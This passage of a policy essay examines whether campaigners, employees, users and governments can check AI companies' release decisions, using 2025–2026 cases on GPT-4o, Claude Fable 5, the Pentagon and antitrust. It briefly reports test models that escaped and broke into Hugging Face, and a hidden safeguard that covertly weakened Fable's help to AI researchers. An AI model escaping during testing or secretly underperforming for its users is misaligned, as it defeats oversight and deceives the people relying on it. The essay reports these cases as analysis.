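If the check depends on employees, it is only partly a check by civil society. Outsiders can still help, for instance by publicising what staff reveal or by offering work to people who resign. Outsiders have more influence at a company whose staff already agree with them than at one that has hired people who don't worry about the risks.

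How much a company would lose by meeting campaigners' demands depends largely on whether it can restrict the dangerous capabilities without restricting the rest of the product. When OpenAI announced the wide release of Astra in September 2026, it said it would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most customers don't need to break into well-protected computers, so the restriction probably did little harm to OpenAI's business. Campaigners could reasonably ask every developer for a similar restriction.

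Other dangers come from a model's general ability. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. A filter on questions about hacking doesn't remove that ability. The company would have to withhold the whole model or slow its progress, which would threaten its main business.

A company might reduce the loss from withholding its strongest model by using it internally and selling the results. Mills reports that some people favour this, with customers getting access through products for business, science or mathematics. Meeting a demand to withhold the model would then cost the company less, but the model would still be in use.

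### Whether rivals cancel out one company's restraint

Suppose one company holds back a capability for six months, but a rival releases an equally capable model after two. The delay protects the world for only two months, and the careful company loses business for the other four. Campaigners therefore need companies they haven't pressed to make the same concession.

*Social Activism and Practice Diffusion* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2015) examines how American universities responded to a 2009 student campaign against the clothing company Russell Athletic. Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. The student group United Students Against Sweatshops put pressure on universities, which were Russell's biggest institutional customers. More than 75 major universities pledged to drop Russell unless it reopened the factory, including many that had not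 faced a campaign themselves. The company gave in within a year.

The students first used protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few universities to drop Russell. The students expected other universities to follow to avoid the same trouble, but few did. Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2016) explain that administrators elsewhere didn't want to give in to intimidation. The students then took workers from the closed factory on a tour of campuses to describe how the company had treated them. The tour persuaded universities whether or not the campaign had targeted them.

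The protests came first, so they may have drawn the attention that made the tour effective. Briscoe and colleagues accept this and see a use for both tactics. Their finding suggests that a published test result is more likely than a blockade to influence an AI company that campaigners haven't targeted. An executive can act on a test result without appearing to give in to anyone.

But a university that dropped Russell could buy sweatshirts from another supplier and lost nothing to universities that stayed, whereas an AI company that holds back may lose customers to a rival. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 and Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its own models, an analyst told Axios that this would probably help Anthropic reach human-level AI first.

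Companies could remove the advantage of going ahead by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to pace itself, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California and asked to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

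Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that antitrust law bars rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would make them. Such an agreement, they argue, would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies controlled it.

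Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start.

US antitrust law lets companies slow down independently, even if they do so for similar reasons. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and posts praising an essay may not amount to one. But the suit makes the San Francisco marchers' demand riskier, since a court might see an exchange of conditional promises to pause as the kind of agreement the plaintiffs describe. Campaigners who ask each company separately for the same safeguard avoid much of this risk, because the companies don't have to talk to one another.

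Open-weight models are a harder problem because they are not far behind the leading closed ones, and several of the strongest come from Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no safety framework, according to an assessment reported by Axios. Western campaigners have little leverage over these companies and no written promise to hold them to. They could press websites to stop hosting the weights, but a determined user would need to find only one remaining copy.

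Restraint by the leading companies can still help if people use the delay to prepare defenses. A few months are enough to repair many software flaws before attackers get a model that can find them, which was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Delay helps much less when nobody knows how to defend against the danger.

### Dangers that begin before release

Models can do harm while they are still in testing, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did. A campaign against public release would not have prevented that summer's escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after the escapes, according to Fortune (2026).

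An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point about the company's own models, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic's August risk report raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's staff were already using the unreleased Model 2 heavily.

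The fifth premise is more convincing for misuse by customers than for misbehavior by the model itself. Keeping the model from the public removes most of the risk that a criminal will use it to attack a power grid, provided nobody steals the weights. The risk that the model will act against its developer's wishes depends on what the developer lets it do, and staff may give it more freedom than customers would.

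Blocking a model's release could increase the danger from its internal use. A company that can't sell its best model has more computing power left to use it internally, including to build the next one. Outsiders would also see less of the model, and independent researchers couldn't look for its faults. To avoid this, campaigners would also have to ask for limits on internal use, and they have few ways to check whether a company follows them.

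For open-weight models the premise can hold only before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### When people press for less caution

Anyone with leverage over an AI company can use it, including people who want fewer restrictions. Between 2025 and 2026, GPT-4o users, developers using Claude Fable 5 and the Pentagon each pressured an AI company, and none of them asked for more caution.

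On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Users objected within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. GPT-4o soon returned to their default menu, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again, according to VentureBeat.

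*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned personal complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users wanted.

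Outside pressure caused OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) confirms that it did so after feedback from some paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. No regulator was involved, and OpenAI made the change that users demanded.

In some respects, though, GPT-4o was the less safe model. OpenAI admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Experts later found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health (OpenAI). *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* reports that a California judge combined thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT (Keegan).

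The users' pressure kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, two weeks after announcing it would, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That could mean hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also had trouble containing the model's potential for harm.

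This is only a partial counterexample. GPT-4o's flattery wasn't a dangerous capability on the scale of finding unknown software flaws, and OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better model, not as a safety measure. OpenAI could also add protection after bringing GPT-4o back. From September 2025 it sometimes moved sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which collected 61,846 posts from the protest up to March 2026, reports that this became a new grievance.

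The dispute over Claude Fable 5 began within hours of its release on 9 June 2026. In a 319-page document about the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weaker help to people building advanced AI models, without telling them. Fable's other safeguards openly passed requests to a less capable model, while this one could alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

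Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up rivals that might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It said it hid the restriction because a visible safeguard takes longer to build, since users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could also be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, its developer team said in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

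Critics objected to the policy for different reasons, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, which would concentrate power without stopping progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

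Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard within about a day, so that Fable would openly pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The timing and Anthropic's explanation leave little doubt that the critics caused the change. The redesign made the limit visible but did not remove it. Willison welcomed the change but still wanted Anthropic to drop the limit entirely.

Developers were therefore pressing partly for honesty, which is compatible with caution and may help it, since outsiders can't assess a safeguard they don't know about. But people can study a visible safeguard and try to get around it, and Anthropic warned that this one might block more harmless requests. In September, Anthropic released updated models meant to address other complaints, including that Fable refused too readily.

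The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of pressure on an AI company to loosen its safeguards. After the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concludes from this that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

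The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. An elected government can reasonably argue that it should decide how its forces use a product, and that it can't depend on a supplier that could change the product for political reasons. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the hidden safeguard in Fable later confirmed this fear by showing that Anthropic was willing to silently alter its models to get the policy it preferred.

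More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's Jeff Dean, filed a statement supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They warned that the official warning label given to Anthropic could harm innovation and discourage debate about AI's risks, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Rivals Unite*. If a company can lose government business and be given such a label for keeping a safety limit, other companies have a reason not to set one.

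The Pentagon acted as a customer when it stopped using Claude but used government power when it applied the label, so this case was only partly private politics. The case still counts against the sixth premise, because a company considering its critics' demands must also consider the government's.

The sixth premise is therefore false as a general rule. People who lose a model or a feature notice at once and know whom to blame, but the people a dangerous capability might hurt don't yet know that they are at risk. In August 2025 users got GPT-4o back within days, while three years of calls for a pause had produced no promise to stop. However, none of these three groups made a company abandon a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. Pressure seems to work against caution mostly when the caution takes away something people already have. Developers could reduce this pressure by testing a safeguard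 before release, when nobody depends on the unrestricted version.

### The objection that nobody elected the campaigners

Even if campaigners could stop a deployment, it isn't obvious they should have that power. They answer to members and donors, or to nobody, and a few hundred committed people may not represent the hundreds of millions who use a chatbot. If they stopped a useful medical or security tool, the people who would have benefited would have no vote in the decision and might never know what they had missed. In Germany, opponents of genetic engineering helped delay a human insulin plant for over a decade, although the insulin proved safe.

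Defenders of these campaigns usually say that campaigners only persuade and the company still decides. This defence works well for an open letter or a boycott, which can succeed only if other people agree. It is weaker when a campaign works through one nervous supplier or investor, because the public then has little say in the outcome.

Another reply is that nobody elected the executives either. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders believe only they should have the final say over advanced AI, and that their sincerity is more worrying than cynicism would be. The first claim goes further than the evidence, since Amodei has asked for laws that would bind his own company. It is hard to dispute that a few executives make decisions affecting everyone, but that doesn't give campaigners a mandate. It is a better argument for leaving the decision to elected governments.

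Government control over deployment has problems too. In June 2026, when the US government was deciding case by case who could use the strongest models, investors and executives complained that they wanted rules instead. One of them, Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Officials who act without published criteria are still elected, or appointed by someone who was, but companies and voters can't easily predict or contest their decisions.

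The objection is strongest against campaigns for a permanent ban and much weaker against demands that a company publish its test results, let outsiders repeat the tests, or wait a few weeks while they do. Such demands leave the final decision to someone else. They also do little harm if the campaigners are wrong, since a safe model is only released a little late, whereas a dangerous one may do irreversible damage. But a delay can grow, as the German case shows, so campaigners who ask for one should say what evidence would end it.

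### Proposals to strengthen the check

Proposals to give outsiders more influence mostly address one or two of the six premises:

| Proposal | Premise it would repair | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Outsiders learn of the danger in time | Outsiders may still have no leverage |
| Access for testers | Outsiders learn of the danger in time | Tests may miss new abilities |
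| Whistleblower protection | Someone with leverage acts | Companies can ignore their staff |
| Antitrust guidance | Rivals don't cancel out restraint | Foreign and open-weight developers may not join |

A disclosure law would help campaigners more if companies had to publish the main risks some weeks before a release, not just on the day. It could also require them to announce when they start using a more capable model internally, which would help with dangers that begin before release. Developers would object that early disclosure helps competitors and tells attackers what to steal. A short public notice, with the technical details going only to officials and testers, would avoid much of both problems. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation because transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

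Testers need a right of access that a company can't withdraw after a bad result, and they need to choose their own tests. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos told Axios that companies could game the benchmarks used in regulation, much as a school can teach to an exam. Independent testers make that harder, especially if the developer doesn't see the questions in advance. Access would do more good if it started before heavy internal use, when the company has the least invested in the model.

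Whistleblower protection would make it safer for employees to act and get information out earlier. California's law already protects staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, if they report a danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover most other employees, or anyone who goes to a reporter as Mills's sources did. Extending it to all staff would be simple, but protecting disclosures to the press is harder because a document that proves a model is dangerous may also explain how to use it for harm. Protecting employees who go to independent testers might be a reasonable compromise.

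With antitrust guidance, rivals would know which safety discussions the authorities consider lawful. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing test results or reports of escaped models is similar. Agreeing to slow down is a much harder case, since it directly limits what customers can buy. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, and only Congress could grant a full exemption.

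None of the four proposals makes it easy for a company to give up its best model, and none stops users or governments from pressing for fewer safeguards. A rule that bound every rival would make restraint easier and protect a careful company from customers who threaten to leave. Seeking such a rule would be public politics, and it would face strong opposition. After the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.
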